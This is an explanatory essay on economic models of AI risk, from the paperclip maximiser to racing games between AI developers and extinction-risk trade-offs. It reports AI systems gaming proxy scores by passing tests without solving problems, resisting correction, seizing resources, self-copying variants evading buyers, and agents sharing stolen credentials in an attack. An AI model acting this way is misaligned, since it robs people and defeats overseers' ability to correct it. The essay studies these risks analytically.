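Suppose a town has one paperclip factory. If it sells Q boxes a day, the price is 10 − Q pounds a box, and each box costs £2 to make. The factory's daily profit is (8 − Q) × Q pounds, which is highest when Q is 4. An owner who wants to maximise profit therefore sells 4 boxes a day at £6 each and makes £16.

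Now suppose a paperclip maximiser is in charge, but it must sell every box and cover its costs. It expands production until the price falls to £2, which happens at 8 boxes. This is the efficient amount, because the eighth box is worth to its buyer the £2 it costs to make, and any further box would be worth less than it cost. Competing profit-seekers would also make 8 boxes in total.

With an extra £9 a day from elsewhere, the maximiser can sell 9 boxes at £1 each, losing £1 on every box. It does far more damage if its goal is to make boxes, whether or not they sell. It then sells 5 boxes at £5 each, which brings in the most revenue, and spends the £25 on making 12, leaving 7 unsold in a warehouse.

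| Goal and circumstances | Boxes made | Price | Value to buyers minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 4 | £6 | £24 |
| Revenue | 5 | £5 | £27.50 |
| Paperclips, must sell them all and cover costs | 8 | £2 | £32 |
| The same, with £9 from elsewhere | 9 | £1 | £31.50 |
| Paperclips, can store unsold boxes | 12 | £5 | £13.50 |

Stross's comparison conflates the second and third rows. A company that pursues revenue stops at 5 boxes, because selling more would bring in less money. If Tesla were a battery maximiser, it would sell batteries at cost.

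A maximiser that can seize its wire, power and labour has no such limit. After the tenth box nobody wants another, even for free, but it keeps making them. By the thousandth box it has used £2,000 of other people's resources to make boxes worth at most £50 to them in total. The same goal produced the best result in the table, in the third row. The only difference here is that nobody can refuse to sell to the maximiser, which is easier to see in the economic analysis than it usually is in the story.

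### Which kind of failure does the story contain?

The harm to the AI's victims is an **externality**, and a tax can work well on a paperclip maximiser that has to trade. Suppose each box also does £3 of damage to a laundry downstream. The efficient amount falls to 5 boxes, where the price equals the full cost of £5. A maximiser that has to sell its boxes and cover its costs ignores the laundry and makes 8, but a tax of £3 a box brings it down to 5. The same tax would cut the profit-seeker's output from 4 boxes to 2.5, further below the efficient amount, and leave the town worse off than with no tax.

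Bostrom's AI doesn't have to trade, so a tax wouldn't restrain it. Bargaining wouldn't either, because people have little to offer it. They could promise to make paperclips for it, but it expects to make more itself from their steel and their bodies.

Correcting the externality would fix only part of the problem. The AI also doesn't do what its own operator wants, which Korinek and Balwit would call a failure of direct alignment.

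Chiang describes the strawberry-picking AI as an absolute monopolist. But a monopolist does harm by making too little and charging too much, whereas Bostrom's AI makes too many paperclips. Unlike a monopolist, it also doesn't need customers. Chiang notes that the firms he worries about escape antitrust scrutiny because they don't raise prices for consumers. Bostrom's AI monopolises power, which matters in the story because nobody is left to stop it.

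The story begins with an agency failure, because the factory's owner delegates a task and gets a result she would never have accepted. The managers in economists' models mostly shirk or enrich themselves, whereas this agent works tirelessly and follows its instructions exactly. The problem is therefore closer to an incomplete contract than to a dishonest employee. A bad choice of agent also explains only why the factory starts making too many paperclips, not why the owner can't then dismiss the agent.

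In ordinary companies, agency problems may even protect outsiders. Shareholders lose money when an executive refuses to do something profitable because it is cruel or because she fears the law. Replacing her with a perfectly obedient AI would solve the shareholders' agency problem but remove a safeguard for everyone else.

A bad factory manager becomes a catastrophe when nobody can enforce property rights, because taxes, contracts and dismissal all need someone able to enforce them. Chiang comes close to this point when he compares the AI's lack of external controls with that of internet companies. He quotes a libertarian motto that the question is who will stop you, not who will let you.

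But "no-holds-barred capitalism" is a misleading name for a system in which people can simply take things, because that is hardly a market. Uber's drivers signed loan agreements on bad terms, but they could have refused. A closer historical parallel is the East India Company, a trading company with its own army. After defeating the local rulers, it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and could then pay for Indian goods with Indians' own taxes. The British state was strong enough to take over the company's territories in 1858, whereas Bostrom's story assumes that no state is strong enough to stop the maximiser.

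### A planned economy with the wrong target

If the AI owns or controls everything, the story has no buyers and sellers. One decision-maker assigns every kilogram of steel, which looks more like central planning than a market. The two may be more alike than they seem. In 1939 the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to plan production mathematically, and found that the best plan implies a price for each resource. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) revives this result for an economy in which machines do all the work, including management.

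In McAllester's model, a process turns some goods into others, and the economy starts with a supply of natural resources. Goods that people buy have market prices. Goods used only in production, such as engines that go straight into cars, have none, so the model gives each one a shadow price, which measures what a little more of it would add to the goods people consume. A plan is optimal when no small change to it would raise the value of consumption at current prices. McAllester shows that a plan is optimal exactly when there is a set of shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

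Suppose the economy has 12 kilograms of steel a day. A bed takes 4 kilograms and sells for £20, and a box of paperclips takes 1 kilogram and sells for £3, with both prices fixed. The best plan is to make 3 beds, worth £60, and the shadow price of steel is £5 a kilogram. At that price, beds break even, since 20 − 4 × 5 = 0, and each box of paperclips would lose £2. A planner who knows the whole economy and managers who each look only at their own profits therefore both choose to make 3 beds.

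If the target changes so that a box of paperclips scores one point and a bed scores nothing, the shadow price of steel becomes one point a kilogram. Paperclips break even, a bed would lose 4 points, and all the steel goes into 12 boxes. The accounts still balance. A paperclip maximiser could allocate its steel with a central plan or with thousands of competing AI managers who trade steel for points, and the outcome would be the same.

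The story therefore resembles a planned economy with the wrong target, but a market with the same final prices would be just as deadly. People in McAllester's economy are protected because their purchases set those prices. He compares buying to voting, and admits that the rich get more votes. He thinks prices would better reflect what people value if everyone had the same basic income.

Soviet planners had bad targets too, such as the number of nails a factory made. But they also lacked information and computing power, and they needed workers and had to feed them. A superintelligent planner in a fully automated economy would have none of these limits. If two automated companies, a mine and a robot factory, sold only to each other, they could both grow for years without making anything a person wanted. Under McAllester's target, that growth would count only if it eventually led to something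 people bought.

McAllester leaves open whether machines could pursue even his target in harmful ways, and the town's paperclip factory is a possible example. Suppose the £2 of resources used for each box could instead produce £2 worth of other goods. An AI that follows his rule and treats current prices as given at each step expands until it makes 8 boxes. But an AI that simply maximises the total value of goods sold, and foresees how its output affects prices, makes only 4, as the monopolist does. The 4 boxes sell for £24 and the saved resources produce another £8 worth of other goods, whereas 8 boxes would sell for £16. This AI therefore raises the measured value of consumption by leaving people without paperclips they want.

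His theorem also describes a static economy, with processes that scale up in proportion. It identifies a good plan but doesn't show how a changing economy would find one, or whether it would stay on target along the way.

### Does the economy have to come first?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) takes the comparison further than Chiang did. It argues that people can't expect to align AI with human values until the economy is aligned with those values. An AI developed in an economy that pursues endless growth may learn to pursue growth too, and might come to treat people as one more resource. The paper proposes replacing growth with the goal of meeting everyone's needs within the planet's limits, and converting the main AI companies into collectively owned non-profits.

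They also want AI to satisfice instead of optimising, by which they mean meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single aim to an extreme. They think a paperclip catastrophe is harder to imagine from an AI with that task than from one that maximises GDP. The target makes sense because it leaves out fewer important things. But an AI that maximised its chance of meeting twenty thresholds would have the same fault as the one that kept recounting its million paperclips. Fixing that fault requires restraint in how the AI chooses its actions, which a change in economic policy doesn't provide.

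Their case for resource caps, such as limits on data centres' energy use or on computing power, is stronger. In the town where each box does £3 of damage, a cap of 5 boxes would hold the paperclip maximiser to the efficient amount and would not affect the profit-seeker's 4 boxes. Money from elsewhere would weaken the effect of a tax on the maximiser, but the cap would still hold. The regulator would need to know the right number and be able to enforce it.

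O'Neill and colleagues are right that a perfectly obedient AI would carry out a company's bad purposes more thoroughly, and companies competing for profit have reasons to skimp on safety. But choosing a good purpose and getting a machine to adopt it are separate tasks, and people who read the story as being about economics tend to overlook the second. In Bostrom's original version, nobody was trying to get rich. The programmers meant well, and a non-profit laboratory in a post-growth economy could make the same mistake.

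## What happens when misaligned AIs work in a market economy?

Bostrom's paperclip story goes from one factory to the end of the world and leaves out wages, prices and other firms. Economists have since built formal models that include them. In some of these models, a misaligned AI restrains itself or is restrained by the market, while in others people end up with nothing to consume.

Prices can remain informative even when buyers make many mistakes. Suppose many households let AIs do their shopping. If half the AIs buy one box of paperclips too many and the other half buy one too few, total demand is unchanged. But if they all buy one too many, the factory makes boxes that nobody wants. *An Economy of AI Agents* explains that prices keep reflecting what people want if each shopper is small relative to the market and the AIs' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Prices would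 stop reflecting what people want if many AIs shared a bias, and might also do so if a seller learned to manipulate the AIs.

### Would a paperclip AI build something stronger than itself?

The jungle model, in which the strong take from the weak, takes each agent's strength as given. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) lets an AI buy strength. The AI starts with none, and buying more is worthwhile as long as the next victim owns more than the cost of overpowering them.

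Suppose ten people each own 10 tonnes of steel. Overpowering the weakest uses no steel, perhaps because the AI can talk him out of his, and overpowering each further person uses 1 tonne more than the last. Overpowering the strongest uses 9 tonnes, so the AI robs all ten. If the amount rose by 3 tonnes each time, overpowering the fifth person would use 12 tonnes, and the AI would stop after four.

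Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. That specialist would use everything it could seize, including the paperclip AI's wire, to become more powerful, and the paperclip AI would be too weak to stop it. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on. It does switch on research AIs, which find better ways to make paperclips but have no power of their own.

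Gans concludes that an AI without the power to take steel can't make people worse off, because it has to trade for the steel instead. This conclusion is too strong even under his own assumptions, because a trade can harm people who aren't part of it. For example, a factory that makes goods for its customers may pollute the water that a laundry downstream uses.

The paperclip AI might try giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seized. Gans expects this to fail because the specialist could never be certain that it had enough power and would keep gathering more, just as Bostrom's AI keeps recounting its million paperclips because it can never be certain of the total.

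However, a paperclip AI has two advantages over people trying to build a safe AI. It may be able to copy its own goal, whereas people must first work out how to express their values in code. It also has less reason to wait until it is sure of its design. If its utility is linear in paperclips, it would switch on a successor that was very likely to betray it, as long as the possible gain was large enough. People who doubt their own design can also leave the job to someone else with similar values, but nobody else is going to build a paperclip maximiser.

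Copying a goal may be hard for AIs like today's, which don't store their goals in a separate file. An exact copy would have the same goals but no new abilities, and training it further could change its goals. A more cautious AI might therefore avoid improving itself, as Gans predicts. He accepts that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goal, and he leaves the question of whether it can to AI researchers. In his column on the paper, Gans suggests that the greater risk is a person who deliberately builds an AI to seek power.

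*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proposes a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which everyone reports how much they value each possible action, the system picks the action with the highest total, and each party pays the cost its wishes impose on others. As paperclip production threatens more of what others need, the total value they place on stopping it rises until it exceeds the value the AI places on continuing. This works only if the AI has to obey the result, and nothing forces it to in the jungle.

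### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) describe a danger that doesn't depend on any AI wanting power. In their model economy, machines run by AI use electricity to make both consumer goods and new machines. Each new machine carries a copy of the software that made it. People own the firms and the electricity and can unplug any machine, but they can't change its software.

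Suppose each machine lasts for one period and makes two units of consumer goods and one new machine to replace itself. A copying error creates a variant that makes 1.9 units of goods and 1.1 machines. If owners treat the two types alike, the number of variants grows by 10 per cent relative to the originals every generation. Starting from one variant among a million machines, variants would be as common as the originals after about 145 generations.

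If buyers can read each machine's software, prices can stop this. Each type then has its own price, and the variant's price can fall to zero. In this example, electricity costs 2 units per machine, because competition leaves owners with no profit. An owner who runs the variant gets 1.9 units of goods and some machines that nobody will buy, so she loses 0.1 and unplugs it. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient economy can resist every variant in this way. But transparency doesn't guarantee this, because if the variant sold for as much as the original, owners would earn the same from either, and the variant would spread even though buyers could identify it.

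Now suppose buyers can't read the software and see only an imprecise measure of how many machines the parent made. Larger errors are steadily less likely, and none exceeds 0.1. An original machine makes exactly one copy, so any reading up to 1.1 could have come from an original, and buyers pay the full price. They can identify a variant only from a reading above 1.1. The table shows how fast variants would spread even if the market scrapped every machine whose parent had such a reading.

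| Copies each variant makes | Chance that buyers identify it | Change in numbers per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | +0.1% |

The variant in the last row makes a tenth as many extra copies as the one above it, but buyers are a hundred times less likely to identify it. A variant that makes few enough extra copies therefore always gets past buyers. Ely and Szentes prove that, however precise the measure is, in the only stable outcome machines make only machines and people consume nothing. People still own all the machines and electricity, but the price of both is zero.

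The proof depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would identify the middle variant 5 per cent of the time, and its numbers would shrink by 4 per cent a generation. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the collapse takes. If the largest error in the table's example were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the fastest-growing variant would gain about 0.005 per cent a generation instead of 0.5 per cent. People could then have a very long time to notice that they had less to consume.

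The model's weakest assumption is that nobody can correct the software. A firm could stop variants from spreading by keeping a master copy of the original and installing it on every new machine. AI companies can similarly discard a bad model and return to an earlier one.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, argues that such choices don't exempt AI development from natural selection, because companies mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, find his argument unconvincing as it stands and point out that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Ely and Szentes's result requires a strongly Darwinian process, in which software passes on its errors and only the market removes them.

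### Falling wages as a restraint

Gabor Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, keeps the AIs' goals fixed and asks whether prices restrain them. His *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* is a general equilibrium model, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market at once. Each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, such as passing tests without solving the problem. It values both the score and the firm's profit, so it diverts capacity until the last unit is worth the same to it in either use:

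m × marginal profit = ψ / (b₀ + b).

The AI diverts capacity b, and ψ is the weight it places on the score. The larger b₀ is, the more slowly the score's appeal to the AI falls as b grows. Diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits every firm, and m is the share of profit firms can expect to keep given that risk.

Suppose marginal profit is 2, ψ is 10 and b₀ is 1. With no risk of disaster, m is 1, so 2 = 10/(1 + b) and the agent diverts 4 units. With a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that halves all income, m is 0.8, so 1.6 = 10/(1 + b) and the agent diverts 5.25 units. It diverts more because the risk of disaster makes useful work less rewarding but doesn't reduce the score.

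Marginal profit also rises when many agents divert more. Diversion leaves firms with less AI work for their staff to use, so they want fewer workers. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until everyone has a job, and cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable. In our example, a rise in marginal profit from 2 to 2.5 would bring diversion back to 4 units, even with m at 0.8.

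Part of this restraint comes from scarcity alone. With Pinter's illustrative values, halving the amount of useful AI work raises the marginal profit from that work by about 59 per cent if wages stay the same, and by 74 per cent once wages fall. Some of the restraint therefore comes at the expense of workers, who earn less.

Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If agents expect little diversion, disaster looks unlikely and profit is worth pursuing, so they divert little. If they expect a lot, pursuing the score looks better than pursuing profit, and they divert a lot. In one illustration, which assumes a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of income, the economy could settle with agents diverting either 3 or 87 per cent of capacity.

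Pinter also asked four language models for plausible values. Each of their 12 sets of central estimates led to a single outcome, with diversion between 1 and 6.6 per cent. This is weak evidence that the problem is small, because the low diversion came largely from the models' own estimates.

### Too much AI, or too little?

When a firm buys AI capacity, it takes wages and the risk of disaster as given. But if every firm buys more, wages rise and the restraint weakens. Agents divert some of the new capacity, which makes disaster more likely and useful work less attractive. Each firm ignores these effects, so firms buy too much, provided the feedback from risk isn't too strong. In Pinter's example, people would be best off with about 14 per cent less capacity than firms choose.

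With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose people buy products that combine software with devices. If device makers get more AI capacity, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which draws the software firms' agents back to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity in one industry and 0.25 per cent in the other. An extra unit of capacity in the second industry reduces total diversion by about 0.02 units, and firms there buy too little capacity.

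A small tax on AI capacity in the first industry therefore makes people better off, while the same tax on the second makes them worse off. Taxing both helps overall. The two taxes no longer have opposite effects if the goods are close enough substitutes, so a government would need to know a lot about an industry before taxing it alone.

Firms can also pay to check their agents' work. More checking doesn't always help, because it increases useful production, which raises wages, and the higher wages partly undo the benefit. But Pinter finds that moving a little money from AI capacity to checking makes people better off.

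The agent in this model shows restraint because it cares about its firm's profit. If it gave profit half as much weight, it would divert 9 units in our example instead of 4. A paperclip maximiser would not value profit for its own sake, so it would divert everything unless it needed the money to make more paperclips.

### Can AIs police one another?

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates an economy that people have no control over. A hundred AI farmers grow barley or hops and trade with each other to make beer. They send some of the beer to people and invest the rest in expansion. A language model from OpenAI makes each farmer's decisions by following a short written constitution, which trading partners can read. Forty farms close each round, and farmers who invest more in expansion win more of the new farms, which inherit the winners' constitutions. Farmers also revise their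 constitutions after each round, and some of the changes are random.

Chassang tested four starting constitutions, running each one ten times for 100 rounds.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Total beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send people at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also refuse to trade with farmers who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
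| Also refuse farmers who don't have such a rule | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Relax these rules when others share little | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Farmers who share expand more slowly than selfish farmers because the beer they send to people doesn't help them grow. Boycotting selfish farmers protects the sharers for a while. But a farmer loses nothing by dropping the boycott while all its trading partners still share, and once enough farmers have dropped it, selfish farmers can trade again. The third constitution prevents this by extending the boycott to anyone who drops it, but many trades are lost as a result.

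That boycott hurts sharers more than selfish farmers once selfish farmers are common. Suppose sharers give away half their beer and the two groups don't trade with each other. If 30 per cent of farmers are selfish, a selfish farmer finds a partner 30 per cent of the time and keeps all the beer, so it can invest an average of 0.3 units. A sharer finds a partner 70 per cent of the time and keeps half, so it can invest 0.35. If 40 per cent are selfish, a selfish farmer can invest 0.4 and a sharer 0.3. The tipping point is one-third selfish, so chance can turn a sharing population selfish more easily than the reverse.

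Farmers with the fourth constitution enforce their rules strictly only while sharing is common, so they can survive when it isn't. They sent people the most beer, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Sharing still declined under all four constitutions, and under the first three it had fallen to about 6 per cent by the last 20 rounds.

The boycotts work only if each farmer can read its partner's constitution and trust that the partner follows it. Chassang admits that it is hard to check whether a real AI follows its constitution, even when a company publishes it. A boycott would also fail if one company owned both the barley and the hops, because it wouldn't need to trade.

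### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, look for conditions in which evolution would favour helpful AIs. They consider families of AIs that share software and hardware, so one fault can disable every member. Each AI can either spend a fraction of its resources on helping people or use them all to multiply. After a failure, people try to restore the AIs that helped them. A family that never helps grows fastest when there are no failures but may not survive one, so some helpful behaviour can be worthwhile as insurance.

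Suppose p is the chance of a failure in each generation, s is how often people correctly judge which AIs to restore, and k is the family's ability to restore itself as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The share of helpful behaviour that evolution favours is then

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and never more than 1. If failures have a 2 per cent chance and helping costs 5 per cent of resources, perfect judgement and complete dependence on people give a share of 40 per cent. If people judge correctly nine times in ten, it falls to 28 per cent. If the family can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can, it falls to 3 per cent, and slightly more independence brings it to zero.

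People may not do their part either. Working out which AIs have helped takes effort but benefits everyone, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. If people judge imperfectly, heavy penalties for unhelpful AIs can favour AIs that only look helpful. Lo and Zhao also find that evolution may favour some helpful behaviour, but too little for humanity to survive. More reassuringly, in their model, AIs that can't recover without people can't drive humanity to extinction, because the AIs also decline as people become fewer.

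The insurance works only if members of a family act independently. If every copy made the same choice at the same time, a family couldn't hedge, and evolution would favour either always helping or never helping. This is a serious limitation, since copies of one model may well behave alike.

### The version without equations

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument in words. It warns that as AI improves, people could gradually lose their influence over the economy and other systems they depend on. Current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, even without hostile AIs or a sudden leap in ability. The paper recommends regulation, international coordination and far more research.

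This account covers more of society than the formal models do. But because it is a verbal argument, it's harder to tell which losses of influence would lead to further losses and which would level off. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### Why the models disagree

Suppose an AI diverts 1 per cent of its factory's output to its own purpose. If it uses that output to raise a test score, as in Pinter's model, the factory loses 1 per cent and prices discourage the AI from taking more. If it uses the output to make extra copies of itself, as in Ely and Szentes's model, there are 2.7 times as many copies after 100 generations, unless buyers can identify them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the diverted resources help the AI to multiply.

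The attack on Hugging Face falls in between. Chassang notes that official reports don't suggest the agents made full copies of themselves. But the agents did share methods and stolen credentials on a message board, and later agents adopted the goals and mistaken beliefs of earlier ones. Misbehaviour could therefore spread without any agent reproducing, which the models of self-copying machines leave out.

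The models also differ in who has to notice the misbehaviour. In Ely and Szentes's model, buyers must be able to recognise a bad machine. In Chassang's, AIs must be able to recognise a selfish partner, and in Lo and Zhao's, people must be able to recognise a helpful AI. In Pinter's model, wages restrain an agent even if nobody is watching, but only because the agent already wants its firm to make money. The AI in Gans's model restrains itself because it can't be sure of controlling a stronger one, so his result would fail if AIs became good at aligning their own successors.

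## Do markets push companies to build AI that is too risky?

Suppose an AI developer worth £200 billion could release its next model six months early by skipping some safety tests. This would add £10 billion to its expected profit and one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world £10 trillion. The added expected harm to the world is £100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only £2 billion. That is less than the extra profit, so it skips the tests.

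A disaster that killed everyone would also kill the company's owners, which gives them a better reason to be careful than money does. But an owner who cares only about herself and her family takes into account only a few of the eight billion lives at risk.

The laundry downstream from the paperclip factory could bargain with the factory or ask the government to tax it. Both remedies are harder to use for an AI catastrophe, because the victims would live in every country and the harm might come years after the profits. Politicians would also have to act while experts still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was.

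### A race between two firms

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two firms race for a prize worth 100. The firms are equally likely to win if both are careful or both are hasty, but a hasty firm beats a careful one nine times in ten. Each hasty firm also creates a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize for both. The table gives firm A's expected winnings, then firm B's.

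| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **A is hasty** | 72, 8 | 32, 32 |

Each firm expects more from being hasty, whatever the other does. Both therefore skimp on safety and expect 32 each, though they would have expected 50 each if neither had skimped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure on real companies, which risk losing market share to less cautious rivals if they delay a release for more testing.

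The outcome changes if haste is dangerous enough. If each hasty firm creates a 60 per cent chance of disaster, a firm that is hasty against a careful rival can expect only 36, so if both firms are careful, neither will switch. But if both are already hasty, they will stay that way, because a firm that became careful alone would expect 4 instead of 8. At 90 per cent, each firm does better by being careful whatever the other does.

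In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found the same pattern in a richer model. Two firms continuously adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only when the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research. The firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, with the leader pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either behavior can last.

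Profit-seeking firms might therefore slow down without government intervention, but a risk too small to deter them could still be far too large for everyone else. If each hasty firm in the table created only a 1 per cent chance of disaster, both would race and lose almost nothing by doing so, while the public would face a 2 per cent chance of disaster.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect any competitor's decision whether to wait, because the catastrophe would hurt them all equally. That would be true of a firm that expected its rival to cause the catastrophe anyway, but the size would matter to a firm whose own caution made the catastrophe less likely.

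### More racers, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI between any number of teams. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

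Suppose there are n teams, and none knows its own capability or its rivals'. If a team at safety level s cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But there was a 1/n chance that the team would have won without the cut, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety.

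The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 1, calculated with their formulas. A higher μ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

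Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Less enmity between teams also makes the race safer. If enmity fell to 0.5, the 60 per cent in the table would fall to 20 per cent.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing about rivals' progress is dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But they assume that each team chooses its safety level only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, firms can respond to each other, and secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. Real AI companies respond to each other all the time, so the newer model is probably the better guide to whether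 they should keep their progress secret.

### How much does racing speed things up?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies as they go from an AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that racing companies would get there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, if the companies followed a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent.

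Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 per cent. If people learned nothing from the research, a slower pace could increase the danger by exposing them to a risky AI for longer.

Companies hurry partly because each ignores the danger it creates for the others, and partly because each wants to win. Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the extra risk to competition to win if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private,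 and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Whether a risk is too high also depends on what people get in return. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year (g) but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use (δ), a number he made up as an illustration. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

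u(c) / (u′(c) × c) < g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An average American values a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10. Because the left side is smaller, people should use the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon they should stop depends on the curvature of the utility function, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of life is then 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when people are about 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much utility as the one before. The value of life is then 7c − 1, which reaches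 10 when people are 57 per cent richer, after four and a half years and with a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, g/δ would be 5, and people shouldn't start at all in either case.

In Jones's second model, society faces the whole extinction risk at once. With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level, so utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. A society choosing between today's living standards for ever and infinite wealth should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. If its living standards would have grown by 2 per cent a year anyway, that limit halves to about 7 per cent.

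Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that takes over the economy's main decisions. They assume growth could then reach about 30 per cent a year, compared with 1.75 per cent if slower human decisions still limited it. The AI might have bad goals from the start, as the paperclip maximiser does, or it might begin with good ones and resist correction when they later prove wrong. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 50 per cent. If it happens, there is a 30 per cent chance of the first failure and, if that doesn't occur, a 30 per cent chance of the second. The chance of extinction or permanent loss of control is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 25.5 per cent.

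The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting. For their figures, Growiec and Prettner assume that people discount the future by 3 per cent a year.

| Curvature (γ) | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: infinite wealth | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 45% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 0.001% |
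| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | – |

When γ is 2 or 3, living longer justifies far more risk than becoming infinitely rich, because the ceiling on utility from consumption doesn't apply to extra years of life. But Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, so anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk.

Growiec and Prettner's limit is thousands of times lower than Jones's, even though γ, the curvature of utility, is 2 in both. The difference comes from how far above subsistence they place people today. They set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. At that level, utility is within about 0.002 per cent of its ceiling, so growth can add almost nothing. If subsistence cost a dollar a day, an average American would consume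 about 110 times the subsistence amount, and the limit would rise to roughly 0.5 per cent.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find a reason for caution that doesn't depend on curvature. In their model, a new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it can't go back. Waiting gives people time to learn whether it is dangerous. In their example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 40 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 3 per cent.

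Under the best plan in this example, the technology reaches every industry in about 40 years. If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6 per cent, that rises to almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology would do more damage. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt it too soon. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across industries, since AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for social networks but disastrous for democracy.

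### Remedies

Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing each industry's use of the technology by the expected damage its firms wouldn't bear. If that damage would be twice the industry's output for as long as the industry was stuck with the technology, the tax on the slower-growing technology in their example would start at about 71 per cent of output and fall to about 12 per cent after 40 years without a disaster. A single rate for all industries couldn't correct the order of adoption, so they also suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries for a time. The European Union's AI Act similarly has stricter rules for high-risk uses.

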